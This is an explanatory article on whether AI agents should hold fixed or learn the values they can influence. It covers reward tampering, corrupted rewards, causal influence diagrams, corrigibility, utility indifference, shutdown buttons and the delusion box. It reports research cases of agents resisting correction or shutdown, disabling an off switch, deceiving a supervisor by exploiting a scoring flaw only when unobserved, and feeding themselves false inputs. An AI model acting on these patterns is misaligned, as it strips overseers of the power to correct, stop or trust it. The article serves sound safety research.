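# Whether an agent should hold fixed or learn the values it can influence

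## What a value input is, and two ways it can go wrong

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. Chess programs, robot vacuum cleaners and algorithms that pick the posts in a social media feed are all agents in this sense. Designers can seldom specify in full which outcomes they want, so they give the agent a value input. This is a channel from which the agent gets its goals, such as a reward signal, a user's rating, the answer to a question, or a setting that a supervisor can edit.

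Value inputs create a difficulty because they are part of the same world as the agent, so its actions can affect them. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. Nothing he does in the game can affect his own brain. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve and is made of the same material as the rest of it. Textbook models of rational choice describe agents like Alexei. A deployed AI system is in Emmy's position, since its actions can affect the computer that stores its reward and the person who rates its answers.

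The designers of such a system can have it judge the future by the value it holds now, even if that value changes later, or have it treat the input as evidence about a value it does not yet know. The two designs can lead to very different behaviour.

### States, actions and rewards

Most work on the question uses the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward). At each time step $t$, the world is in a state $S_t$ and the agent takes an action $A_t$. A transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the world moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$. Each state also yields a numerical reward $R_t$, and a standard reinforcement-learning agent maximises the expected sum of rewards over an episode of $m$ steps.

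A state can be just the positions of the dirt and furniture in a house. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) points out that it can also be the whole universe as physics describes it. The model does assume that time comes in discrete steps, that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and that the agent can choose freely among its actions.

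A policy is a rule for what the agent does after each possible history, the full record of actions and observations so far. If the agent sees the whole state and knows what earns reward, its policy only has to depend on the latest state. An agent still learning what earns reward needs the full history, because past rewards carry information about it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) therefore defines policies over whole sequences of states, actions and observed rewards.

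Everitt, Hutter and colleagues drop the textbook assumption that collecting reward amounts to doing the task. They distinguish the intended reward function, which the designers or users want the agent to serve, from the implemented reward function, which actually scores the agent at a given time and is typically a computer program running nearby. Both use the same scoring function $R$ with different parameters, $\Theta_*$ for the intended function and $\Theta_t$ for the one implemented at step $t$. In state $S_t$ the agent observes the reward $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, while the designers care about $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$. Only the implemented parameter has a time index, because someone, possibly the agent, can edit the program.

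### Corruption and influence

A value input is corrupt when it misreports the value it is meant to convey. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues make this precise with a corruption function $C_s$, which turns the true reward $\dot R(s)$ in a state into the observed reward:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

Where $C_s$ returns its input unchanged, the report is accurate. The paper's hypothetical household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The sensor then shows the maximum whatever the robot has achieved, so $C_s$ maps every true reward to 1 in that state. The paper also cites a real case from a boat-racing game, in which a trained agent scored well by circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but lost every race. Random noise is a milder problem because it averages out over many readings, whereas more time in the shower only produces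 more false maxima.

Influence is a different matter. A value is influenceable when the agent's own actions can help to cause its content. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by placing a person's reward function, labelled $\theta$, among the things that can change. Their transition function is

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t),$$

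which gives the probability of each next state together with each next $\theta$, given the agent's action. They read $\theta$ broadly: it covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including beliefs and emotions.

In the corruption model, the true reward function stays fixed and only the report of it is wrong. The influence model instead describes a change in the value itself, which can happen even when every report of that value is accurate.

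Suppose an executor must carry out a will that damp has left half legible. The will is a corrupt input that may well mislead her, and the house may go to the wrong cousin. But she cannot change the value itself, which is what the testator wanted, because he is dead. It is therefore sensible for her to look for better evidence of his wishes, such as an earlier draft or the solicitor's notes.

Advertising is the opposite case. *Effects of Advertising on Food Consumption Preferences in Children* (Ponce-Blandón, Pabón-Carrasco et al., 2020) describes a randomised, double-blind experiment with 421 children aged four to six in a Spanish city. In three of four pairs of products, the children preferred the one that the experimenters had advertised. The children might have misreported their preferences, naming the familiar box because it seemed to be the right answer. *Food packaging cues influence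 taste perception and increase effort provision* (Enax, Weber et al., 2015) describes an experiment that makes this less likely. In it, 179 schoolchildren rated three identical snacks in different packaging. The packaging changed how the snack tasted to them and increased the effort they made to get it, which they probably would not have done just to give the right answer. The Spanish experiment measured only short-term preferences, so it is weak evidence of a lasting taste. Still, if advertising has made a child like a snack and she says that she likes it, her answer is true, but advertising has changed the preference she is reporting.

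Flattery can cause both problems at once. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people on AI advice about personal conflicts. In one, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel of their own in a live chat with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. The conversation changed those who got the flattering model, who came away about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to make amends. In the two experiments with written scenarios, the rise in conviction was larger, at 62% and 43%. Participants also rated the flattering answers as better in quality. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), they judged both kinds of AI objective at the same rate, so they showed no sign of allowing for the flattery. Their rating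 is therefore too high, and so corrupt, if it is meant to measure how good the advice was. A company that cared only about repeat custom would find the same rating quite accurate, because these participants were also more inclined to come back.

An agent can also corrupt an input without changing the value it is meant to reflect. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) imagine a robot that finds paperclips easier to make than pencils. It asks its supervisor a question in a way that makes "paperclips" the almost certain answer. The supervisor's preference between paperclips and pencils hasn't changed, but the answer no longer gives any information about it. A designer therefore has to ask separately whether the agent can affect the input and whether it can affect the value.

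### Two treatments

Write $k$ for the present step. A standard agent chooses actions that maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t).$$

Each future state gets its score from the rule in force when that state arrives. The agent can therefore raise the total score by bringing about better states or by bringing about a rule that gives higher scores.

Holding the value fixed means replacing $\Theta_t$ with $\Theta_k$, the rule implemented now:

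$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

This is current-reward-function optimisation. A more generous rule tomorrow adds nothing to this sum directly, because tomorrow's rule does not appear in it.

Learning the value means scoring every state by the intended rule, $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$. The agent has only probabilities over what $\Theta_*$ might be, and its actions cannot change $\Theta_*$. In one version, direct learning, the agent treats users' ratings, corrections and instructions as evidence about $\Theta_*$.

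An agent that holds a value fixed evaluates every plan by its current value, but that value can still change. At step $k$ the agent judges every future by $\Theta_k$. If a user then edits the rule, at step $k+1$ the agent judges every future by $\Theta_{k+1}$, and it may start undoing its earlier work. Similarly, a person might fill the freezer according to today's appetite and want something else by Friday. Whether the agent would try to prevent the edit depends on how it predicts its own later behaviour.

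Everitt, Hutter and colleagues found that nearly all the designs they examined use one or both of these approaches, and that each has drawbacks. An agent that plans by the current value can act inconsistently over time as that value changes. A hidden value is harder to specify and takes more computing power to optimise.

The treatments also suit different problems. Holding the rule fixed removes one reason for changing it, but if the current rule is wrong, the agent will pursue the wrong thing until someone corrects it. An agent that learns can discount a bad report if it has a sound account of how bad reports arise. But learning assumes there is a settled value to discover, which is true of the dead man's will and much less obviously true of the child's taste in snacks. A badly built learning rule adds another danger because it may be riggable, meaning that the agent's behaviour can steer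 what it "learns".

### Reading a causal influence diagram

Researchers draw a causal influence diagram to find out whether a design gives an agent something to gain from interfering with its value input. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines the diagram as a directed graph with no cycles and three kinds of node. By convention, squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for chance events and other facts about the world, and diamonds for utilities, the quantities whose sum the agent maximises. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. An arrow into a circle or a diamond means that the node it comes from may causally affect the node it points to. Arrows into a square show what the agent knows when it makes that decision, and its policy can depend only on that information.

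An instrumental goal is something that the agent can bring about and that raises its score. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who must decide whether to put a lecture online and who wants the students to do well in a test. The decision affects attendance, and attendance affects test results, so the lecturer may gain by controlling attendance. Illness among the students also affects attendance, but the lecturer has no power over it. A variable in the diagram can be an instrumental goal if it lies on a path of arrows from the decision to a utility, as attendance does and illness does not.

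Everitt, Carey and colleagues define the test formally. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the agent's total utility, and let $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ be what that utility would have been if the variable $X$ had responded as though the agent had chosen $d$, with the decision's other effects unchanged. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, under every optimal policy, some choice of $d$ makes the expected value of $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ differ from that of $\mathcal{U}$, given what the agent observes. They prove that a diagram with one decision $D$ admits such an incentive if and only if it contains a directed path from $D$ through $X$ to a utility node.

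Half of the theorem is easy to see. If no path leads from $D$ to $X$, then $X$ takes the same value whatever the agent does. If no path leads from $X$ to a utility, then $X$ does not affect the score. In both cases $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ equals $\mathcal{U}$, so there is no incentive.

A diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot prove that there is one. If there is a path, the diagram "admits" the incentive, which means that the incentive exists under some set of numerical relationships consistent with the diagram. The actual relationships may be different, because an arrow means only that one variable can depend on another, and the real dependence may be zero.

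A content recommender shows both uses. The posts it selects affect the user's opinions, and her opinions affect her clicks, which the system maximises, so the system may have something to gain by shifting her opinions. If this user clicks on any picture of a cat regardless of her politics, it has nothing to gain, but the diagram is the same. If the designers instead reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, no path runs from her changed opinions to the reward, and the incentive is gone whatever numbers are attached to the diagram. This conclusion holds only if the diagram is accurate. If the prediction model has picked up the effect of earlier posts on her opinions, there is still a path from her changed opinions to the reward, and the diagram omits it.

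Another rule helps with agents that learn. If every path from a variable to a utility runs through the agent's own later decisions, the agent can gain only better information by affecting that variable, as when someone wipes a thermometer before reading it.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues acknowledge several limits to the method. The analyst must already know the causal structure. The diagram does not show how strong an incentive is, and it is poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time. Researchers still use the method. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) builds its formal account on these diagrams, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists applications of related models to reward tampering, honesty, deception and manipulation.

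### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues test each design in the same small gridworld, a board of square cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Its intended task is to gather diamonds in one part of the board, the goal area, and keep rocks out, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds in that area minus the number of rocks there.

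To put the reward function within the agent's reach, they add three special tiles. Two of these hold reward parameters, and the observed reward at step $t$ is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

Each parameter is either $+1$ or $-1$, and it flips when the agent steps on its tile. The remaining tile represents the user. Visiting it sets the parameters to their intended values, $+1$ for diamonds and $-1$ for rocks. The episode begins with the wrong rule, which rewards rocks instead of diamonds. The designers count on the agent to visit the user tile and stay off the parameter tiles, but nothing on the board forces it to.

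The arithmetic is short. Suppose the board has one diamond and two rocks, and the goal area has room for all three.

| What happens to the rule | Diamond parameter | Rock parameter | Best delivery under that rule | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent avoids all three tiles | −1 | +1 | Both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| The agent visits the user | +1 | −1 | The diamond | 1 | 1 |
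| The agent sets both parameters to 1 | +1 | +1 | Everything | 3 | −1 |

An agent that maximises observed reward takes the last option. It sets both parameters to 1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. From the starting rule, it only has to step once onto the diamond parameter's tile and keep away from the user. Since reward arrives at every step, the agent gains more than it loses by making this detour in any reasonably long episode. By the intended measure, it does worse than an agent that never moves.

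In the causal influence diagram for this setting, the action $A_1$ affects the next reward by two routes. One goes through the state $S_2$, which includes the positions of the rocks and diamonds, and is the route the designers want the agent to use. The other goes through the implemented rule, $\Theta_2$. This second route shows only that tampering may be an instrumental goal, and we need the numbers on the board to show that it is one here. If the starting rule already gave the maximum reward in every state, the route would still exist, but the agent would gain nothing by changing the rule.

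The user in this example wants diamonds throughout. The agent corrupts the input but doesn't change what the user values, so this is corruption without influence. In an ordinary Markov decision process, described by states, actions and rewards, stepping on the diamond parameter's tile is just a good move. It counts as tampering only once someone has specified that these tiles are the implemented reward function and under what conditions that function is supposed to match the intended one.

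## Holding the reward function fixed while planning

An agent that optimises its current reward function scores every later state by $\Theta_k$, the reward function it has when it chooses an action. It cannot tamper with $\Theta_k$, because $\Theta_k$ was set before it acted.

On the rocks-and-diamonds board, the starting rule rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent flips the diamond parameter, it will later deliver the two rocks and the diamond, which scores only 1 per step under the starting rule. If it leaves the parameters alone and delivers just the two rocks, it scores 2. An agent that foresees its own later behaviour therefore has no reason to tamper, although it still collects the wrong objects.

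### From the Gödel machine to observation-utility agents

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues trace the idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who may have been the first to run into the problem, while designing a self-improving program. *Gödel Machines* describes this program as one that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Its initial code contains a proof searcher and axioms about the hardware, the code itself and a utility function (a rule that assigns a number to outcomes). Schmidhuber's survey *2006* (2007) adds that a rewrite may even destroy the proof searcher, if the program has proved that this is useful.

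Whether a rewrite counts as useful then depends on which utility function is used to evaluate it. If a proposed new function could be used to evaluate itself, the easiest rewrite to justify would be one that gave every situation the top score. To avoid this, Schmidhuber had the machine simulate the future and score it with the function it already had.

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) argued that a reinforcement learner in the real world has only one possible goal, to maximise expected reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. It proposed an alternative, the observation-utility agent, which computes a utility from its history of actions and observations.

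Abram Demski contrasts two kinds of agent in *Stable Pointers to Value II*. A standard reinforcement learner predicts what its utility subsystem will output and acts to raise that output. An observation-utility agent evaluates each candidate plan with its current utility subsystem and uses the result to choose what to do. Similarly, someone offered a drug that makes any life seem splendid can consider how satisfied they would feel after taking it, or what they now think of the life they would lead.

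Demski calls the standard learner's failure the easy problem of wireheading. Wireheading refers to experiments in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed a button for stimulation and forgot to eat and sleep. Judging plans by the current subsystem solves the easy problem. A hard problem remains because the subsystem must still define something like "how much the human likes the plan", and an agent can usually manipulate whatever that definition refers to.

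### When self-modification is harmless

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out what else such an agent needs. In their model, every action has two parts, a move in the world and a choice of the agent's utility function for the next step, $u_{t+1}$. A parallel version lets the agent choose its next policy. They assume the agent can make any such change at any time. This exaggerates what real systems can do, but a guarantee that holds under this assumption also covers agents that are less able to modify themselves.

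Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it computes the value of an action. The paper compares three ways. With the history left out of the notation, and with $\gamma$ as a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later utility, they are

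$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}\left[u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}\right],$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}\left[u_t + \gamma V_t^{\pi}\right],$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}\left[u_t + \gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}\right].$$

Here $V$ is the value of everything that follows. The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant and realistic agents score the future with their current utility function, $u_t$. The ignorant agent assumes that its current policy, $\pi$, will keep choosing its actions, whereas the realistic agent predicts that the policy it is about to install, $\pi_{t+1}$, will choose them.

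As an invented example, let $\gamma$ be 0.9, so that a steady utility of $x$ per step is worth $10x in total. Suppose the agent averages 0.5 per step while it tries to win, but would average 0.1 by the original measure once it had no reason to try.

| Agent | Value of typing the command | Value of playing on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 5 | Changes its function |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | May do either |
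| Realistic | 1.4 | 5 | Keeps its function |

The hedonistic agent's figure is the highest possible, $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the paper proves that switching to the constant function is optimal for such an agent in every situation. At worst, the agent then pursues only its own survival. The ignorant agent is indifferent between keeping a good policy and installing a ruinous one, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent's figure of 1.4 comes from one more step of good play followed by a long stretch of bad play.

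The main theorem is that if the realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later switches to will also act optimally by the original utility function. Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that there is an optimal policy that doesn't modify itself, but an ignorant agent has such a policy too, among many bad ones. The 2016 theorem covers all the optimal policies, however the agent breaks ties. It applies only to situations the agent actually reaches, and it assumes that neither the utility functions nor the agent's beliefs about the world depend on the modifications.

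Self-modification is therefore harmless if and only if the agent anticipates how the change will affect its behaviour and judges the result by its current utility function. The designers need not add a penalty for self-modification, which would also discourage worthwhile changes such as faster code. But harm in the theorem means harm as judged by the initial utility function, $u_1$. Everitt, Filan and colleagues acknowledge that the realistic agent will resist its designers if they got $u_1$ wrong and try to replace it. If the designers intended the function to improve as the agent learned, the agent will have reason to modify itself so that it no longer learns.

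### Time-inconsistency

If a user corrects the rule after the agent has pushed rocks into the goal area, the agent will push them back out to make room for the diamond. This behaviour is time-inconsistent, even though at each step the agent acts correctly by the rule it has at the time.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent, which both score the future with $\Theta_k$ and differ only in how they predict their own later actions. A TI-considering agent (TI is short for time-inconsistency) predicts that each later action will follow whatever reward function is in force at the time. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if all its later actions will follow today's reward function, which may be false. The realistic agent of 2016 is TI-considering, and the ignorant agent corresponds to the TI-ignoring one.

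A TI-considering agent has a reason to protect its current reward function. Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) restates it with a chess robot. The robot would resist a change to its utility function that made it also play checkers, because it would then play less chess. It would accept a change only if refusing were worse by its own standard. For example, a system facing shutdown might accept a partial change of goals, and a very poor one might take payment to promote a marketer's products.

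In a causal influence diagram, the argument appears as the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$. The first action affects the next rule, which affects the next action, which affects a state that the first rule will score. The path shows only that the agent may gain by influencing $\Theta_2$. Concluding that it gains by preserving the rule requires excluding other reasons to influence it, which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues do with three assumptions.

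The reward function must be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. It isn't private if others can read the agent's code. The agent might then install a more cooperative reward function so that a trading partner would see it and offer better terms.

The function must also be uninformative, so that knowing it does not help to predict the next state:

$$P(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t, \Theta_{1:t}) = P(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t).$$

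The assumption fails if the reward function contains information about the world. An agent might change its reward function just to see how the user reacts, because it can learn something useful from the reaction.

Finally, the reward function must be state-based, meaning that the reward at each moment may depend on the state of the world then, but not on which reward function the agent has. A designer who subtracts points whenever the function changes breaks this assumption. That penalty would discourage tampering, but it would also give the agent a reason to stop the designer from correcting a mistake in the function.

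Under all three assumptions, the only instrumental goal that a TI-considering agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it (the paper's Claim 2). Accepting a new function still counts as preserving the old one if any behaviour that is optimal under the new function is also optimal under the old.

Under Claim 3, the TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the reward function. It plans as if its current policy will choose every later action, so no path leads from $\Theta_2$ to its score. The claim needs only the private and state-based assumptions, provided the agent also plans as if it will not observe its later reward functions, and so can expect to learn nothing from changing them.

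On the board, the TI-considering agent uses the starting rule to compare two futures. If it avoids the user, it will deliver both rocks and score 2 per step. If it visits the user, its corrected successor will deliver the diamond and score −1. It therefore avoids the user's tile and gathers rocks. The TI-ignoring agent expects 2 per step either way because it assumes it will keep delivering rocks after the visit. It doesn't avoid the user or touch the parameter tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

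This good result depends partly on the layout of the board. A wall stands beside the agent's starting cell and the user's tile lies just below it, so the agent would have to take a detour to miss the user. If the user were in a far corner, the same agent would walk straight to the rocks and keep the wrong rule for the whole episode.

### Does a fixed function entrench a mistake?

The current function, by which the agent judges everything, may be wrong. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *Corrigibility* that this remains a problem even when the agent understands it. Suppose an agent that maximises $U$ learns that its programmers meant it to maximise $U^*$. Switching to $U^*$ would be a loss as measured by $U$, so the agent has an incentive to prevent the switch, and perhaps to convince the programmers that $U$ was what they wanted. Soares and colleagues doubt that penalties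 for deception would help, because a penalty only gives the agent a reason to search for ways of influencing people that the penalty's definition doesn't cover.

An agent that is uncertain about the right values still has the problem if it judges the future by its present mixture of values. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows this with a deliberately absurd agent that can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. The agent thinks it equally likely that cakes are good and that deaths are good, and it can ask which is right before acting.

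If the agent does not ask, it causes three deaths, which its mixed values score at $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. If it asks, it has an even chance of hearing "cake" or "death". After "cake", it would bake one cake, which its present values score at 0.5. After "death", it would cause three deaths, which they again score at 1.5. The average is 1, so the agent does not ask. It would want to bake the cake if it heard "cake", but its present values give that future a low score.

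Planning as a TI-ignoring agent is one reply to the objection, because such an agent has no reason to resist correction. But the 2016 paper listed this indifference as a danger. An agent indifferent to changes in its reward function will let a user fix the function, but will also let a stray command ruin it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether protecting the function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. Letting the user change it seems better while the designers are still likely to have got it wrong.

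### Compensating the agent for a change

Another reply leaves the agent's predictions accurate and adjusts its utilities instead. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) begins with a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it misbehaves. The detonator alone achieves little, because the AI will plan to seize it first. If the AI valued being blown up and carrying on equally, it would gain nothing by seizing the detonator. The designers can arrange this without understanding the AI's utility function, by subtracting the utility the AI expects if the detonation happens and adding the utility it expects if the detonation does not happen.

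Soares and colleagues apply the method to a shutdown button. Let $U_N$ be the utility function for normal work, which may be faulty, and let $U_S$ reward the agent for shutting down properly. The agent takes a first action $a_1$, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and then takes a second action. Simply switching from $U_N$ to $U_S$ when someone presses the button creates an incentive in one direction or the other. If shutdown pays too little, the agent will accept a cost to prevent the press. If it pays too much, the agent will try to cause the press, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. They therefore add a compensation term to $U_S$:

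$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a_1].$$

Suppose the agent expects 100 from normal work and 30 from a proper shutdown. Then $f$ is 70, and the agent expects 100 whether or not anyone presses the button. The term doesn't depend on the second action, so after a press the agent still does best by shutting down properly.

Armstrong extended this from shutdown to any change of values. When a signal moves the agent from utility function $u$ to $v$, its overall utility becomes

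$$v - \mathbb{E}(v \mid u \to v) + \mathbb{E}(u \mid u \to u) + C,$$

where $u \to v$ means that the change goes through, $u \to u$ means that something blocks it, and $C$ collects the constants from earlier changes. The agent acts as a pure $u$-maximiser before the change and as a pure $v$-maximiser afterwards. It gains nothing by hastening the change or by blocking it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give a more everyday example. A robot at a concert hands out wristbands to people it judges to be adults, and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. It loses a point if it checks someone's ID itself, or if a random human check finds that it got a wristband wrong. It gains a point for each drink it serves to a wristband wearer. It expects about 0.50 points per guest if it judges honestly by appearance and 0.99 if it gives everyone a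 wristband, so it gives everyone a wristband. If it receives a corrective reward when it moves from the door to the bar, the later sales no longer affect its decisions at the door, and it goes back to giving wristbands only to people who look old enough.

Soares and colleagues describe two of the serious weaknesses in these methods. One is that an agent with the compensation term will not give up any utility, however little, to keep its shutdown mechanism working. Suppose it is writing software for heavy construction machines, and that machines that ignore the button would save it 0.01 units of effort but make a shutdown disastrous, worth −1,000 instead of 30. The compensation then rises from 70 to 1,100.01. The agent now expects 100.01 instead of 100 whether or not anyone presses the button, so it builds those machines. Armstrong accepts that an indifferent AI might dismantle its own button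 for raw materials, and says that designers must combine indifference with more active measures. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists a wish to preserve the switch among the aims of this research, and the compensation term does not provide one.

The other weakness comes from the conditional expectation. Before the observation, the agent maximises $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a_1]$. Suppose a coin toss gives it 10 units for heads and nothing for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, then "not pressed" implies heads and it expects 10, so it builds the arm. The arm ensures that tails occurs only when the button is pressed, the case in which the agent is compensated, but it doesn't make heads more likely.

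Soares and colleagues think that counterfactual reasoning might fix this second fault, perhaps in the way the TI-ignoring agent does. That agent assumes it will stay in charge whatever happens, instead of conditioning on nobody intervening, so it gains nothing from the arm. But it has no more reason than the compensated agent to build machines that obey the button.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also point out that the correction is unstable, because an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the corrective reward from its own code. They suggest shrinking the subtracted part by a tiny fraction, so that the agent slightly prefers to keep the correction.

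### Which learning algorithms ignore interference

The agents described so far plan with an explicit objective. Many real systems instead learn from trial and error, and whether they ignore interference can depend on one term in the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are standard algorithms that keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step they move the estimate towards a target:

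$$\text{Q-learning: } R + \gamma \max_{a} Q(S', a) \qquad \text{Sarsa: } R + \gamma\, Q(S', A').$$

$S'$ is the next state and $A'$ is the next action. Q-learning assumes the best available action will follow, while Sarsa uses the action that did follow. If a supervisor keeps halting the robot in a corridor, the halts therefore lower Sarsa's estimate of the value of entering that corridor.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that Q-learning and a modified "Safe Sarsa" ignore such interruptions, while ordinary Sarsa does not. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the result to any setup where the executed action can differ from the one the policy selected. They distinguish Empirical Sarsa, which learns from the executed action, from Virtual Sarsa, which draws the next action $A'$ from its own policy. They also tested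 an evolution strategy, which evaluates each policy only by the total reward it earns.

They trained all four algorithms in three small environments. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables an off switch. In another, a bottle of whisky on the path gives a small reward but makes later moves mostly random. In the third, the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and in either it can do the task properly or exploit a flaw in the scoring. Doing the task properly gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw gives one point more in each. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the run and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

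| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Behaviour under the simulating supervisor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Tries the exploit in reality, and the supervisor aborts the run | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Same as Q-learning | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Retreats to simulation and exploits the flaw there | 1 |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | Works properly in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality | 3 |

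Q-learning doesn't disable the switch because it doesn't account for later changes to its own behavior, and it drinks the whisky for the same reason. Designers can change this by letting the agent observe the action it chose rather than the random one it executed. The effect of drunkenness then becomes part of how the world works, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky.

The evolution strategy earns the most because it deceives its supervisor. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are the better agents here despite their low scores, since their failures show the supervisor that the scoring is flawed.

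The evidence applies to reward functions only by analogy, because the supervisor in these tests changes the agent's actions and not its rule. Using this analogy, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest that some variants of Sarsa may be naturally TI-considering, and that Q-learning and similar methods may be naturally TI-ignoring. The proofs about Q-learning and Sarsa also cover only learners that store a separate estimate for every state-action pair, and the Q-learning result requires the learner to try every pair infinitely often.

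### Corrections the agent can see coming

A TI-ignoring agent plans as though no correction will come, even one that its user has announced for Wednesday. Armstrong proves an equivalent result for his compensated agent. Suppose this agent can gain 5 units today, as measured by its current function, or 6 if it waits until Friday, and it knows that its function will change on Wednesday. It waits because 6 is more than 5, but by Friday it is pursuing something else and gets neither amount.

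The same agent will sacrifice anything that counts under its next reward function to gain slightly under its current one. If it collects rocks today and knows it will collect diamonds tomorrow, it would still smash a diamond today to reach one more rock. Armstrong regards this as a necessary, though possibly undesirable, feature of indifference. An agent that gave weight to tomorrow's function would spare the diamond, but it would also care what that function turned out to be.

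A TI-considering agent does use the forecast of how Wednesday's correction will change its later behaviour. The best response under its current reward function is usually to prevent the correction.

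## Why a fixed reward function can still be fed false inputs

An agent that judges every future by its current reward function gains nothing by switching to a more generous one. It can still gain from false readings, because the function relies on information about the world. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. Its reward function is still the one the designers wrote, and it gives the correct reward for the position it receives.

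A reward function is a program, so designers can test it on any input. They can't easily test how that input depends on the world, since they would have to put the world into each state. This dependence remains even when the agent can't change the definition of success. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, trains small networks to avoid harming people in simulated worlds, and fixes the definition of harm before learning begins. The definition refers to what happens to the person, but a "witness", such as a sensor, must still make that person's state observable.

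### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, describe an imaginary device that gives an agent complete control of its inputs. They split the environment into an inner environment, where the real task is, and a delusion box between it and the agent. Each action has two parts, a move in the inner environment and a program $d_t$ for the box. If the inner environment produces the observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives

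$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

The box starts by passing everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau ask which kinds of agent would reprogram it.

A reinforcement learner would, because its reward is part of its observation and it can set that part to 1, the maximum. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the box's existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Trying to use the box is worth at least $p$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even if the agent would get perfect reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

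$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from the real task will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists. If it expects 0.9, it will use the box by the time it is about 91% sure. Doing well at the real task raises the threshold, but an agent that is certain the box exists will use it unless its reward from the real task is already perfect.

A goal-seeking agent has a fixed utility function that rewards it when its observations match a goal. Given a "delusion box" that lets it alter its own observations, the agent programs the box to produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success. Ring and Orseau add that the Gödel machine's design would not prevent an agent from using the box. Its safeguard applies to rewrites of the utility function, and the agent can use the box without making any.

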